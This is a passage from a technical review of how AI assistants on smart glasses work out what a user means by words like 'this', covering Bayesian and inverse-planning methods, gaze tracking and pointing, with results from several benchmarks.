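The values 0.27 and 0.64 come from Ryskin and colleagues' data on 76 pairs of people, who took turns telling each other which picture to click. Speakers mentioned size 98% of the time when both partners could see a big and a small banana, and 8% of the time when there was just one banana. When only the speaker could see the second banana, they mentioned size 66% of the time. Solving 0.98ω + 0.08(1 − ω) = 0.66 gives ω = 0.64, so speakers gave their own view more weight than their partner's. When the same people listened, their eye movements implied a weight of about 0.27, so they mostly adopted the speaker's view. The comparison is rough because the listening figure depends on a debatable assumption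 about how glances relate to interpretation. Both weights fell during the session as people relied more on their partner's view.

The weight also depends on how obvious the difference in views is. Heller and Stevenson (2018), in *Modelling reference production using the simultaneity approach*, found that speakers gave their own view a weight of only 0.08 when a dark background marked the objects that their partner couldn't see. The weight was 0.52 in an earlier experiment, where speakers had to remember that their partner had missed a demonstration, such as one of a crayon shaped like a Lego brick. Smart glasses are closer to the crayon case, since nothing marks what the user has overlooked.

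Some evidence doesn't support the idea that human listeners weight the two views. If they did, a phrase that becomes clear early from only one view should take longer to understand than one that becomes clear early from both, but less time than one that becomes clear late from both. Barr and colleagues found instead that listeners were slower with the first kind of phrase than with the last. One explanation is that people struggle to hold two incompatible pictures of a scene at once. Software need not have that difficulty, so weighting could be a sensible design for an assistant even if people don't do it.

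Heller and Brown-Schmidt argue that people keep separate representations of themselves and their partner and continually compare the two. An assistant could do the same by recording what the user has probably noticed alongside what its own sensors have picked up. This matters for events as well as objects. In the milk order, if a housemate emptied the carton in front of the camera while the user was reading a message, the user may not know that the milk has run out. The empty carton is then a poor clue to what the user meant, though it may still be worth mentioning.

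In *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe a system that infers the beliefs and goals of each person in a scene using only what that person saw, heard, said or did. They tested it on MMToM-QA, a set of questions about a person searching for something in a house. With the language model GPT-4o, it answered 90% of the questions about the person's goal correctly. When it could use the complete record of events, including ones the person couldn't have known about, accuracy fell to 76%.

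### From objects to goals

An assistant that knows what "this" refers to often still needs to know the user's goal to work out what the user wants done with it. Inverse planning infers the goal from the user's actions, much as the Bayesian listener infers the referent from the user's words. It looks for the goal that would make those actions sensible, which reverses ordinary planning, where the goal is known and the actions have to be worked out. If a cook has taken out flour, eggs and a whisk, for example, making pancakes explains those choices better than making toast does.

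Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, combined this with language in a system called CLIPS. They assume that a person with a goal g works out a joint plan, π, which covers what both the person and the assistant should do. The person then acts on the plan and may mention parts of it aloud. Leaving out a term for how the environment changes and one for the decision to speak, the assistant computes:

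P(g, π | actions, words) ∝ P(g) × P(π | g) × Π P(a_t | s_t, π) × P(u_t | s_t, π)

Π multiplies the terms after it over every time step t. At each step, a_t is the person's action, s_t is the state of the environment, and u_t is what the person says, if anything. The action term follows a rule much like the speaker's in the rational speech act model. An action becomes exponentially less likely as the expected cost of reaching the goal that way increases. For the words, CLIPS simulates the next part of the plan, selects a few important actions, and has a language model estimate how likely someone would be to describe those actions in the person's words.

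The product includes the person's actions but not the assistant's. Otherwise, an assistant that had so far stood still could treat its own inaction as evidence that the person's plan didn't need help.

CLIPS then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals that remain possible, so it sometimes doesn't need to identify the right one. In one test, the person asks it to unlock a red door, and there are two. Only one leads to both of the gems the person might be after, so CLIPS unlocks that one. In another, the person says "this" door while standing equally close to two doors, and CLIPS picks the one that fits the person's likely plan. In a simulated household, the person lays out three plates and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to infer that it should bring three of each.

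The tests used 30 problems on a simulated grid of doors, keys and four gems, and 25 in the simulated household. On the grid, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for human participants. Its average fell to 0.55 with only the words and 0.31 with only the actions, so each added information the other lacked. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision-language model, averaged 0.29, barely above the 0.25 expected from an even split over the four gems.

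That last score is now out of date, and the comparison was not quite equal. GPT-4V had to work out the layout from one image per problem, while CLIPS received a formal description of the environment that listed every door and key, so it didn't have to recognise anything. An assistant in a real kitchen has to build that description from video before inverse planning can begin, and the planner treats any mistake in the description as fact.

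CLIPS also considered every possible goal in turn, which is feasible with four gems but not with every dish that someone could cook. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) identifies this reliance on hand-specified goals as a shared limitation of Bayesian methods. A short list can still be enough for a narrow task. The system in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) helps a person operate a robot remotely. It updates the probabilities of a set of known goals based on which way the operator steers and where they look.

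For open-ended tasks, later systems use language models to propose the goals. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a cooking robot that hears "I want a quick Italian dinner" and sees the person boil water. A language model lists plausible dishes, scores each one against the words and actions, and revises the list after every new action. The robot made significantly fewer mistakes than versions that used only words or only actions. However, its probabilities rest on a language model's estimates of what fits, not on an explicit calculation of how much effort each plan would take. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) also keeps a list of candidate goals, but replaces the planner with a language model that predicts what the person would do under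 each goal, from the person's own viewpoint, and compares the predictions with what the person did.

### Explicit inference or a single model?

A developer could instead give the words and images to one vision-language model trained end to end, meaning that training adjusts every step from input to answer together. Such a model has no separate prior, likelihood or list of candidates that anyone can inspect. The robot in *HEIR* (2026) works roughly this way. When a person says "Bring me that folder", a general-purpose model receives the transcript, first-person images with the person's gaze drawn on them, and the robot's own camera views. It returns a description of the task, the objects involved and a rough plan. The researchers prompted the model and did not train it further on their data.

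The main attraction of prompting a language model is breadth. Nobody has to list the possible goals in advance or decide how much an empty carton should count, because the model has learned a lot about milk and shopping from its training data. Prompting can also be faster. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026), a review, contrasts the quick responses of prompted language models with the heavy computation that Bayesian methods can require. Good results don't always require explicit inference. *CEMIR vs. FISER* describes a system called Tomcat that interprets incomplete instructions with a prompted language model and no Bayesian step, and matches human participants on a task its designers built to test it. In *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models* (2025), vision-language models got much better at picking out referents over successive trials when they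 had the relevant earlier exchanges, though abstract shapes remained difficult.

Explicit inference makes mistakes easier to trace. If an assistant orders oat milk by mistake, a developer can look at the table and find that the weights for the empty carton were reversed. An end-to-end model can produce an explanation too, but the explanation may not describe the computation that led to the order. An explicit calculation also keeps the less likely interpretations and their probabilities, which an assistant needs to decide whether to ask before acting. A vision-language model can state a probability when prompted, but the developer has to check separately that the figure is reliable.

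The structure also appears to improve accuracy. On the MMToM-QA questions about goals, Liao and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 scored 50% alone and 91% within their system, while people scored 88.5%. Alone, the model scored 98% on questions about the person's beliefs, so its difficulty seems to be inferring goals from behaviour. But the system works from a text record that combines the video with written descriptions, so the result applies to reasoning about a scene that something else has already interpreted. Newer models may also have closed some of the gap.

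Most recent designs combine methods. CLIPS, for example, already used a language model to estimate the likelihood of the words. Such a model may misjudge which words a person would have chosen if its own descriptions differ from people's. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) cites evidence that vision-language models describe objects quite differently from people, adding needless detail and often failing to single out the right object.

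Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, move the Bayesian calculation into training. Their model watches someone's actions and produces several guesses about the goal, m₁, m₂ and so on, with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on. During training it receives a reward:

R = Σ qᵢ × [log P(actions | mᵢ) + log P(mᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ × log qᵢ

The bracketed term is high when a guess explains the actions well and is plausible to begin with. A planner or a language model estimates both. The last term, the entropy, is higher when the probabilities are spread over several guesses, so it discourages the model from settling on one too early. Training doesn't require labels for the person's real goal. After training, the model produces its guesses in a single pass, without running the planner.

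The researchers measured how much time an assistant saved a person on a task by using these guesses to help. In a simulated household, a small model with 4 billion parameters saved 2.3% before this training and 19.1% after it. It saved only 5.2% without the entropy term, and 10.3% with a single guess instead of several. Among larger models without the training, Gemini 3 Flash saved 17.7% and GPT-5.2 saved 9.4%. In a simpler grid world, the larger models didn't help at all, because their guesses changed so often that the assistant kept reversing direction. The larger models answered without extended reasoning, since the assistant had to act in real time.

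Twelve people then did the household tasks. The trained small model saved them 19.7% and Gemini 3 Flash saved them 23.4%, a difference too small to be statistically significant with so few participants. A capable general model can therefore match the explicit approach on some tasks without special training. But the small model needs far less computing power, so it is easier to run on a device the user carries.

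## Can gaze show which thing the user means?

In the milk order, the oat milk had the highest prior because the user had mostly been looking at it. Gaze is an obvious clue to what a word like "this" refers to, and it usually takes the user no effort to provide. How much weight an assistant should give it depends on how closely people's eyes follow what they are asking about, and on whether a model can use the gaze recording.

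### What people leave to their eyes

In *G-VOILA* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024), 21 people wore eye-tracking glasses in a supermarket, a museum or a furnished room and put questions to an imagined assistant that never replied. They had already seen their gaze drawn on live video, so they knew what the assistant could supposedly sense. They asked 418 usable questions. Pronouns appeared in 68% of the questions in the supermarket, 48% in the museum and 43% in the room, while 20%, 40% and 39% respectively left out some constraint on the answer. For about two thirds of the questions, participants expected the assistant to work out from their gaze which object or objects interested them.

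These shares may be higher than in ordinary use. The experimenters showed participants a script of a conversation between friends and encouraged them to try different ways of asking. Participants would probably have learned to be more explicit if an assistant had replied and sometimes misunderstood them.

However, people seem to adjust their wording to what an assistant can sense. In *GazePointAR* (Lee, Chu and colleagues, 2024), 12 people looked for a recipe that used a particular jar of Rao's marinara sauce. All 12 named the sauce to Google's voice assistant, which could only hear them. With GazePointAR, a prototype on a headset that tracks gaze, all 12 said "this". Three of them weren't sure how to pronounce "Rao's", and saying "this" meant they didn't have to try.

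### The eyes move on before the question ends

People often look at a thing well before they ask about it. In the G-VOILA recordings, the first look came 4.62 seconds before the question on average, with a median of 3.48 seconds. The longest look at something relevant lasted about 1.1 seconds, compared with 0.75 seconds for something irrelevant. The share of looks directed at the referent was highest while the person was saying the pronoun and fell afterwards.

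Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these recordings in *Resolving Ambiguity in Gaze-Facilitated Visual Assistant Interaction Paradigm*. They counted how often what the person was asking about was missed by their fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot). More than 20% of fixations missed throughout the question, and about 50% missed near the end.

GazePointAR took a single gaze reading just after the user finished speaking, which is roughly the worst moment. It then replaced the pronoun in the question with a description of whatever lay at that point. For example, it changed "How much is this?" to "How much is a bottle with text that says Naked Mighty Mango 290 calories?" and sent that to the language model GPT-3. The prototype gave satisfactory answers to 13 of the 32 questions that participants made up. An improved version did so for 20 of the 48 that the lead researcher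 asked over five days. The software also often failed because it couldn't recognise the object or lacked the information to answer. But a single gaze reading couldn't be enough for "which is healthier, this or that?", because the user looks at two things in turn.

Gaze helps most when it is taken from around the time the user starts to speak. In *IRIS* (Madinei, Karmakar and colleagues, 2026), 10 people asked questions aloud about photographs while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. A vision-language model received the question, the photograph and a copy marked with crosses where the person had looked within a second of starting to speak. It answered 77.2% of ambiguous questions correctly, compared with 35.2% without the marked copy. On questions with an obvious referent, the crosses made no significant difference (86% with them, 83% without). The most informative looks came between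 about 0.2 seconds before the start of speech and 0.4 seconds after it. Giving the model every fixation also worked better than giving it none, but the later ones added noise.

An assistant can't rely on one fixed delay between eyes and words, however. *G-VOILA* found the peak at the pronoun, which may come well into a long question. In *Look and Tell* (2025), an analysis of 2,504 spoken mentions of objects, gaze came before the mention only 41% of the time, and the look and the words overlapped by about a third of a second on average. Keeping several seconds of gaze and matching them to the words therefore seems sensible, and the assistant will need to do so anyway when a user compares two things.

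The IRIS result is also close to a best case. The participants sat in front of a screen, the scene didn't move, and the laboratory tracker's average error was below one degree.

### From a point to an object

Gaze is harder to track with glasses, because the tracker's accuracy changes when the glasses move on the face. *GazeAgent* (2026) points out that research on interpreting gaze mostly uses existing recordings and ignores this drift. At a distance of two metres, an error of one degree shifts the estimated gaze point by 3.5 centimetres, and an error of four degrees shifts it by 14 centimetres, far enough to land on the next carton.

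Even an exact gaze point doesn't show how much of the scene the user means. Wang, Shi and colleagues give the example of someone looking at a flower in a vase on a shelf, who may be asking about the flower, the arrangement or the shelf. One of their participants stood before a stack of seafood tanks and asked about a particular fish. The user's words can help, since "recommend a dish for this" probably refers to one kind of fish. The path of the eyes can also help, because a sweep across the tanks suggests an interest in the whole selection. Transparent objects cause a related problem. In one of the IRIS failures, the person's gaze landed on tinted glass, and the model gave the wrong colour for the building.

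Wang, Shi and colleagues built a working assistant to measure what gaze contributed and tested it with 16 new participants, who marked the objects they had meant. When questions didn't name the object, the answers covered 58.6% of those objects without gaze and 80.1% with it. Coverage was 62.9% when the assistant used gaze only to choose which video frames to examine, and 72.5% when it used gaze only to choose where in the image to look. When participants named the object, the answers covered 93.6% without gaze and 97.3% with it.

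Using the centre of the camera image in place of gaze, which is roughly what glasses without an eye tracker have to do, gave 62.7%. This improvement was about a fifth of the one from real gaze. Most smart glasses on sale therefore miss most of the benefit, unless the user turns to face the object squarely or holds it up.

### Ways of giving gaze to a model

A developer can crop the image around the gaze point, mark the point on the image, describe it in the prompt, or add it to the model's internal representation of the image.

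Cropping removes competing objects but also context. A shopper in the G-VOILA study asked "can I drink it now", and a close-up of a bottle wouldn't show that they were in a supermarket and hadn't paid. As a compromise, the assistant in *From Gaze to Guidance* (Danry, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) sends a model both the full image, with a red dot at the gaze point, and a small crop around the dot.

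*In the Eye of MLLM* (Peng, Hua and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods on a benchmark called EgoGazeVQA, which has 1,757 multiple-choice questions about 913 short first-person videos with recorded gaze. Each question has five options, so guessing would score 20%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for people and for the best model tested, Qwen2.5-VL-72B. "Spatial" questions are about where things are, "temporal" ones are about order, and "causal" ones are about why the wearer did something.

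| Form of gaze | Spatial | Temporal | Causal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1 | 45.2 | 79.3 | 60.5 |
| Coordinates in the prompt | 60.0 | 50.7 | 84.2 | 65.0 |
| Red circle on each frame | 59.7 | 48.1 | 84.1 | 63.9 |
| Map of gaze over the whole video | 64.3 | 50.3 | 84.3 | 66.3 |
| People, with gaze marked on the video | 80.7 | 75.6 | 95.2 | 83.8 |

The map is a single heatmap that gives more weight to later looks and to places the wearer looked at again. It did best here, but the gaps between methods are small. With GPT-4o mini, all three methods came within 0.3 points of each other, and each added less than two points. Peng and colleagues also tried cropping with three simpler models, whose scores changed by less than half a point. Those models were barely better than guessing without cropping, so this is weak evidence of how cropping would work with a capable model.

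A model can't easily make up for a missing eye tracker. When Peng and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-72B estimate the wearer's gaze from the video, its score rose by 1.0 point, compared with 5.8 points when it was given measured gaze. On one of the three sets of videos, the estimated gaze made the answers slightly worse.

EgoGazeVQA is an indirect test of whether gaze reveals what a user means, because many of its questions are about gaze itself. For example, one is about what the wearer looked at after picking up the game controller, which a person with a real request would rarely ask. The test may also favour models in the Qwen family, because a Qwen2.5-VL model wrote the questions and answers, although human annotators checked them.

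Peng and colleagues also trained a smaller Qwen model on about 500 of the questions and tested it on videos from other datasets, without giving it any gaze data. Its score rose from 54.0% to 69.5%, a much bigger improvement than gaze gave the larger model. They suggest that the training directed the model's attention to the relevant objects. It may also have learned what correct answers tend to look like when an AI model writes all five options. Either way, much of the benchmark can be answered without knowing where the wearer looked.

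### Training a model to discount stray glances

The remaining method changes the model. A vision-language model typically divides an image into small square patches and turns each patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. *Voila-A* (2024) introduced a way to feed such a model a heatmap of the user's gaze on a single image. Wang, Chen and colleagues extended the idea to video with GLARIFY, a system that also learns to reason about irrelevant looks.

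Recording gaze is expensive, so the training data uses mouse movements instead. In an existing dataset, people describe a video while moving the mouse over whatever they are describing. GPT-4o turned these descriptions into about 72,000 training questions with answers. Each question has a direct version and an indirect one, which uses pronouns and leaves out context, as people do when they assume their partner is looking at the same thing.

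A mouse trace follows its subject more closely than the eyes do, so the researchers added noise. If the trace covered every frame, they replaced one frame's trace with the trace for an unrelated phrase, such as a description of the background. They therefore knew which frame was misleading, which wouldn't have been possible with real gaze. If some frames had no trace, they copied the subject's trace into the gaps.

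Each example also includes a written chain of reasoning. It starts with the ambiguous word, goes through what the trace covers in each frame, and rules out anything that doesn't fit the word. For example, "he" should refer to a man, even if the trace also passes over a chair. If several candidates remain, the answer is the one that received the most attention.

Inside the model, the heatmap for each frame is divided into the same patches as the image. A small added layer converts each heatmap patch into a list of numbers, z, as long as the image patch's embedding, v. The model then works with their sum:

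ṽ = v + z

Unlike cropping, this keeps every patch, so the model still has the whole scene. The new layer adds only 0.034% more parameters to the base model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B.

Training has two stages. The first trains only the new layer, using questions with plain answers. The second uses the worked examples to train that layer together with the part of the model that does the reasoning.

Wang, Chen and colleagues tested the result on 2,000 indirect questions from videos they had kept out of training:

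| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model, no gaze | 28.3% |
| Further training, no gaze | 26.7% |
| Gaze added, no training in reasoning | 29.85% |
| Gaze, with worked reasoning in both stages | 31.7% |
| Full GLARIFY | 38.05% |

Gaze alone raised the score by about 1.5 points, which could be chance in a test of this size, while the full method raised it by nearly ten. The order of training mattered as much as the reasoning, since the model trained on worked reasoning from the start gained only 3.4 points. It apparently had to learn what the heatmap meant before it could learn when not to rely on it.

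The test is weaker evidence about real users. It contains no eye movements, only mouse traces with the kind of artificial noise that GLARIFY was trained on. Real stray glances are more frequent towards the end of a question, and the test doesn't reproduce this. GPT-4o wrote the questions and reference answers, and a model graded the responses. Human ratings did favour GLARIFY. For example, one annotator's factual accuracy scores on 100 responses averaged 8.51 out of 10 for GLARIFY and 7.79 for the base model. The experiment supports training models to expect irrelevant glances, but GLARIFY still failed on more than 60% of the questions, so it isn't ready to decide which carton to order.

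### Larger and newer models

Models with more capacity make better use of gaze, but they still score well below people in published tests. Lee, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *StreamGaze*, wrote 8,521 questions about 285 egocentric videos with real gaze recordings. The videos average nearly 14 minutes, and the model must answer without seeing what comes later. *GazeQwen* (2026) reports scores of 82.7% for people, 53.4% for GPT-4o and 47.8% for a small Qwen model. Feeding gaze into the small model's inner layers raised its score to 63.9%, so a weaker model with suitable training can outperform a stronger one without it.

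In a later version of *StreamGaze*, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are among the models that perform substantially worse than people. Both now have successors, which may do better. *LookAnything* (2026) covers other 2026 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, but its task is to follow the gaze of people in a picture, so its results don't show whether a model can use the wearer's gaze.

Another approach uses gaze only during training, so the finished model needs no eye tracker. In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026), a model trained this way was about as accurate as the strongest comparable model. The share of its claims that matched the part of the image it cited was 4.4 percentage points higher than when it was trained without gaze. This training could help an assistant attend to the parts of a scene that people generally find relevant, but it can't show which of two jars a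 particular user is looking at.

### Looking at something and showing it

Suppose the shopper with the nut allergy asks "is this one all right?" while looking at a cereal bar on the shelf. The assistant could infer from the shopper's gaze that the question is about that bar, but it would have much better evidence if the shopper picked up the bar and held it in front of the camera.

People look at things mainly to see them. Danry and colleagues note that the same look may reflect confusion, checking, curiosity, familiarity or planning. The shopper may look at a rival bar to compare prices, or at a bright packet unrelated to the question. An assistant that assumes the user means whatever they look at will sometimes answer about the wrong item. By contrast, people rarely hold an object up to a camera unless they want someone to see it.

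Showing an item also does more to establish common ground than looking at it. Shoppers who hold up a bar know it is in view and can expect the assistant to assume the question is about it. With gaze, they may not know which glances the tracker recorded or whether it located them correctly.

GazePointAR's headset displayed a white sphere at users' estimated gaze point, yet five of the 12 users weren't sure where to look when they asked about a handwritten equation. In another task, which involved two objects, one participant said, "I really want to know what it thought I meant". Users can stare at an object on purpose to show that they mean it, but this takes effort, and the lead researcher's eyes grew tired after about fifteen minutes. Pointing at the object or picking it up is more familiar, but requires a free hand.

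Gaze is still useful as a first guess that the user can easily correct. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes Gazeify Then Voiceify, a system that lets users select an object by looking at it and correct errors by voice. Danry and colleagues instructed their assistant to use tentative language and to check with the user before explaining anything. The same caution applies to what the assistant stores. *When Interpretations Persist* (2026) separates statements about what a user looked at from statements that add a guess about what the user is doing or will do next. For example, a stored note that the user wants oat milk may have been wrong from the start, even if the tracker accurately recorded that the user looked at it.

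## Can models follow a pointing finger?

Pointing, like holding something up, is a deliberate way to show what a question is about. An ordinary camera can record it without an eye tracker, but the assistant still has to work out what the user is pointing at.

### From a finger to an object

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Plug-and-Play Clarifier*, do this with explicit geometry. Their system adds separate modules to an existing vision-language model, including one that puts questions to the user. The pointing module works from a single image:

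1. It finds the outline of the hand and estimates a depth map, D, which gives the distance to the nearest surface at every pixel.
2. It locates the base and tip of the pointing finger, and uses D to convert both into positions in three dimensions.
3. It draws a ray from the base through the tip, in the direction v = (tip − base) ÷ |tip − base|.
4. It looks for the point p on the ray with the smallest value of |depth(p) − D(p)|, where D(p) is the depth map's value at the pixel where p appears. If the two depths nearly match, the ray has met a surface there.
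5. It crops the image to a box containing both the hand and the target, with a wider margin for distant targets, and sends the crop to the model with the user's question.

An invented example shows why this needs three dimensions. Positions are given in centimetres to the right of the camera, above it and in front of it. The base of the user's finger is at (15, −20, 40) and the tip is at (14, −18, 48), so the ray from base to tip moves 1 cm left and 2 cm up for every 8 cm forward. On a wall of shelves 200 cm away, the ray meets a jar of honey at (−5, 20, 200). In the camera's image, however, the fingertip overlaps a jar of mustard at (58, −75, 200), more than a metre from the honey, because the mustard is directly behind the fingertip from the camera's position.

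The object nearest the finger in the picture is usually not the one the user means, because glasses sit at eye level and people often point from lower down. It would be the right one if the finger almost touched it, or if the camera looked straight along the finger. Extending the finger's line across the flat picture works better, but the line can cross more than one object. In this example it also crosses a jar of jam at (15, −10, 200), at a place in the picture where the real ray is still a metre short of the shelves. Only the depth shows that the ray passes in front of the jam.

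The geometry is sensitive to small errors. If the depth map puts the fingertip 1 cm too far away, the ray hits the shelves about 13 cm from the honey, possibly two jars along. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *VistaRef*, report the same weakness in their own system, and add that a ray may cross several overlapping objects. *GIVE* (2026), which draws the finger's ray on a robot's camera image, notes that pointing at either of two neighbouring objects can look almost identical. People also may not point exactly where they mean. According to *GVT3D* (2026), they seldom hold the arm perfectly straight, so a ray from shoulder to fingertip can miss the target. That finding is about arms, but a slightly bent finger could cause a similar error.

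Yang and colleagues tested the module on 500 pointing questions with images from smart glasses. The module raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 67.4% to 72.6% and GPT-4o's from 65.2% to 69.0%. Across eight models, the gains were between 3 and 7 points. Keeping the hand in the crop seems to help, since marking the target with a dot on the full image gave scores about 4 points lower. The main cause of failure was poor depth estimates for thin or reflective surfaces, which let the ray pass through the intended object. The geometry took less than 0.4 seconds on a desktop graphics card, while the language model took more than five seconds.

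### What general models get wrong

*Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well vision-language models follow a pointing finger without such a module. Its benchmark, EgoPoint-Bench, has 10,567 questions about simulated images and 1,162 about real ones. For the simulated images, software placed a hand in a virtual room, turned it until the index finger pointed at a chosen object, and discarded the image if anything blocked the line between them. For the real images, eight volunteers wearing smart glasses pointed at things, mostly in shops and homes, and named them aloud.

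Some questions are about basic properties, such as what the object is or what colour it is. Others are about its use, its position or the text on it. Some are trick questions, for instance about a part the object doesn't have. In the multiple-choice questions, one wrong option is meant to be something else in the same image, so recognising the scene isn't enough to pick the right answer.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The researchers kept 1,929 of the simulated questions for testing and used the rest for training.

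| | Simulated | Real | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.8 | 96.0 | 95.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.4 | 72.0 | 62.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.2 | 71.8 | 62.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 54.8 | 66.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.3 | 58.1 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, after training | 81.4 | 72.0 | 77.8 |
| Guessing | 31.1 | 28.9 | 30.2 |

The combined score probably understates how well Gemini 3 Pro would do in a shop, because most of the test images are simulated and it did much better on real ones. It still scored 24 points below people on the real images, where it correctly answered 83% of questions about text but only 67% of those about basic properties.

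Li, Gao and colleagues sorted 400 wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B into three types. In the two most common types, the model either chose an object right next to the finger, like the mustard in the example above, or ignored the gesture and answered about something prominent or distant. In the third, the model found the right object but reasoned wrongly about it, so judging the pointing direction more accurately would not fix these errors. In one real image, a user points at a white jacket, but perspective makes the finger appear closer to the brown jacket beside it. Both models got the question wrong.

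A user might try to prevent such errors by mentioning the gesture. The benchmark uses three levels of wording: explicit ("the object I am pointing at"), a phrase about location ("that thing over there"), and a bare pronoun ("this"). On real images, Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.6% with the explicit wording and 72.8% with the pronoun. On simulated images, it scored 51.0% with the explicit wording and 59.5% with the pronoun. Qwen3-VL-32B showed the same pattern, though GPT-5 mini did slightly better with the explicit wording on simulated images. The levels use different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of these gaps. A person who hears "the one I'm pointing at" will look at the speaker's hand, but mentioning the gesture didn't reliably help the models.

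### Learning to point from simulated hands

Training on the simulated questions raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on real images from 58.1% to 72.0%, level with Gemini 3 Pro. This is encouraging because simulated images are cheap to produce and come with exact labels. The trained model also corrected 57% to 72% of the errors the researchers had sorted, depending on the type of error and image.

But some of the improvement may have little to do with following the gesture. Gemini 3 Pro wrote questions for both the simulated and the real sets, so a model could learn patterns in how it writes them. Results from an older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, suggest this happened. After training, its score on real trick questions rose from 69% to 95%, but its score on basic properties rose only from 36.5% to 37.5%. It seems to have learned to spot trick questions without getting better at finding the object. Qwen3-VL-8B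 also improved most on trick questions, but it gained 13 points on basic properties, which is better evidence that it learned to follow the gesture.

All eight models Li, Gao and colleagues trained improved less on real images than on simulated ones. The simulation aligns the finger exactly with its target, and the researchers acknowledge that real pointing is more complicated.

### One token for each view of the hand

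Choi, Miles and colleagues (2026), in *Do You See What I Am Pointing At?*, extend the problem to video. The test set of their benchmark, EgoPointVQA, has 672 multiple-choice questions about 300 real clips, each a few seconds long, which people recorded with Meta's Ray-Ban glasses. There are six types of question:

- reference: what the object is
- attribute: its colour, shape or material
- counting: how many similar objects are in view
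- spatial: where it is in relation to other things
- temporal: the order in which the user pointed at several objects
- feedback: what the object does, or whether it suits the user's purpose

Their method, HINT, gives the model a separate description of the hand. A hand-tracking program estimates the three-dimensional positions of 21 keypoints, such as joints and fingertips, in each frame. That makes 63 numbers, k, which a small network converts into a single token, H:

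H = W₂ σ(W₁ LN(k))

A token is a list of numbers that the model processes like a piece of text or image. LN rescales the 63 numbers, W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, and σ is a fixed function that lets the network represent more complicated relationships. The system inserts H beside the image tokens for the same frame, unless the tracker's confidence score for detecting a hand is below 0.5.

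This method uses about 18,000 training questions, most of them about simulated videos, to teach the model where a finger is pointing, whereas ray casting calculates it. In a test with 32 frames, the method increased the time per answer only slightly, from 2.58 to 2.84 seconds.

With HINT, the model InternVL3-14B averaged 68.1% over the six types of question, compared with 26.2% for guessing. That was 5.4 points more than it scored without HINT. Part of that gain could come from the additional training, so Choi and colleagues trained a smaller version, InternVL3-8B, with and without hand tokens. Its score on reference questions was 66.1% before this training, 68.5% after training without the tokens, and 75.0% after training with them.

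They also gave the smaller model the hand information in other forms. An arrow drawn from the fingertip raised its reference score only slightly, from 68.5% to 70.2%, and keypoint coordinates in the prompt made almost no difference. Drawing the keypoints on the frames reduced the score to 57.1%.

A larger model without hand tokens, Qwen3-VL-32B, averaged 67.5%, almost the same as the best HINT model. Qwen3-VL-32B was much better at counting (66.7%, compared with 54.2% for the HINT model) but much worse at reference questions (63.7%, compared with 73.8%), so the hand tokens still seem useful for identifying the object. GPT-5 did best on reference questions, with 75.6%, but got only 53.6% of the temporal questions right.

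Another result is relevant to glasses that take a single picture when the user asks a question. When Choi and colleagues replaced the 32 evenly spaced frames with the clearest frame of each gesture, InternVL3-8B's reference score fell from 66.1% to 61.3%, and the larger version's fell by 3 points. The surrounding video apparently gave the models useful information that one clear image of the gesture didn't.

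### Drawing a box around the target

In the first two benchmarks, a model may answer wrongly because it chose the wrong object or because it misunderstood the right one. *Beyond Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the choice of object more directly. Its dataset, EgoPoint-Ground, has 15,338 images, about two fifths of them real and the rest made with AI tools. In the main task, object localisation, a model receives an image, the position of the hand and a phrase such as "this object" or "that boy", and has to draw a box around the target. The box counts as correct if its overlap with the annotators' box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover.

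On real images, the best general-purpose model in the test, Qwen3-VL-8B, got 70.1% right. Li, Liu and colleagues then had a Qwen3-VL model, without further training, first estimate the direction of the hand, then list the objects along that line, and then choose the one that best fitted the phrase. This raised the score to 81.8%, compared with 91.8% for people. The dataset also includes questions about the target, which were harder. The best model answered 54.4% of them correctly on real images, while people answered 87.7% correctly.

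In further tests, Qwen3-VL-4B scored about 70% when given both the phrase and the hand's position, 68% with only the phrase, 61% with only the hand's position, and 57% with neither. The hand was visible in every image, so the model may have responded to it without being told where it was. The target may also be the most obvious object in many of the images. Either way, a score of 70% doesn't mean that the model traced the finger to the object 70% of the time.

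Models trained for the task do much better. In *PointVG-R*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to find the hand, then the fingertip, then the ray, and finally the target. It got 83.6% right on a test set they built from EgoPoint-Ground, where people got 88.5% and no untrained model reached 50%. Finding the hand appears to matter most. When the training rewarded only the final box, the score was 79.2%. Adding a reward for locating the hand raised it to 83.3%, and further rewards for the fingertip and ray added only 0.3 points, though they made the boxes fit more tightly.

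VistaRef, a specialised detector from Li, Zhu and colleagues, scored 93.9% on real images, slightly above the human score that Li, Liu and colleagues reported. The two tests differ somewhat, and people can lose marks for drawing a loose box around the right object. VistaRef only draws boxes, so an assistant would need another model to answer the user's question. Still, the result suggests that a single image often contains enough information to find the target, and that general-purpose models fail to use it.

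### How the benchmarks compare

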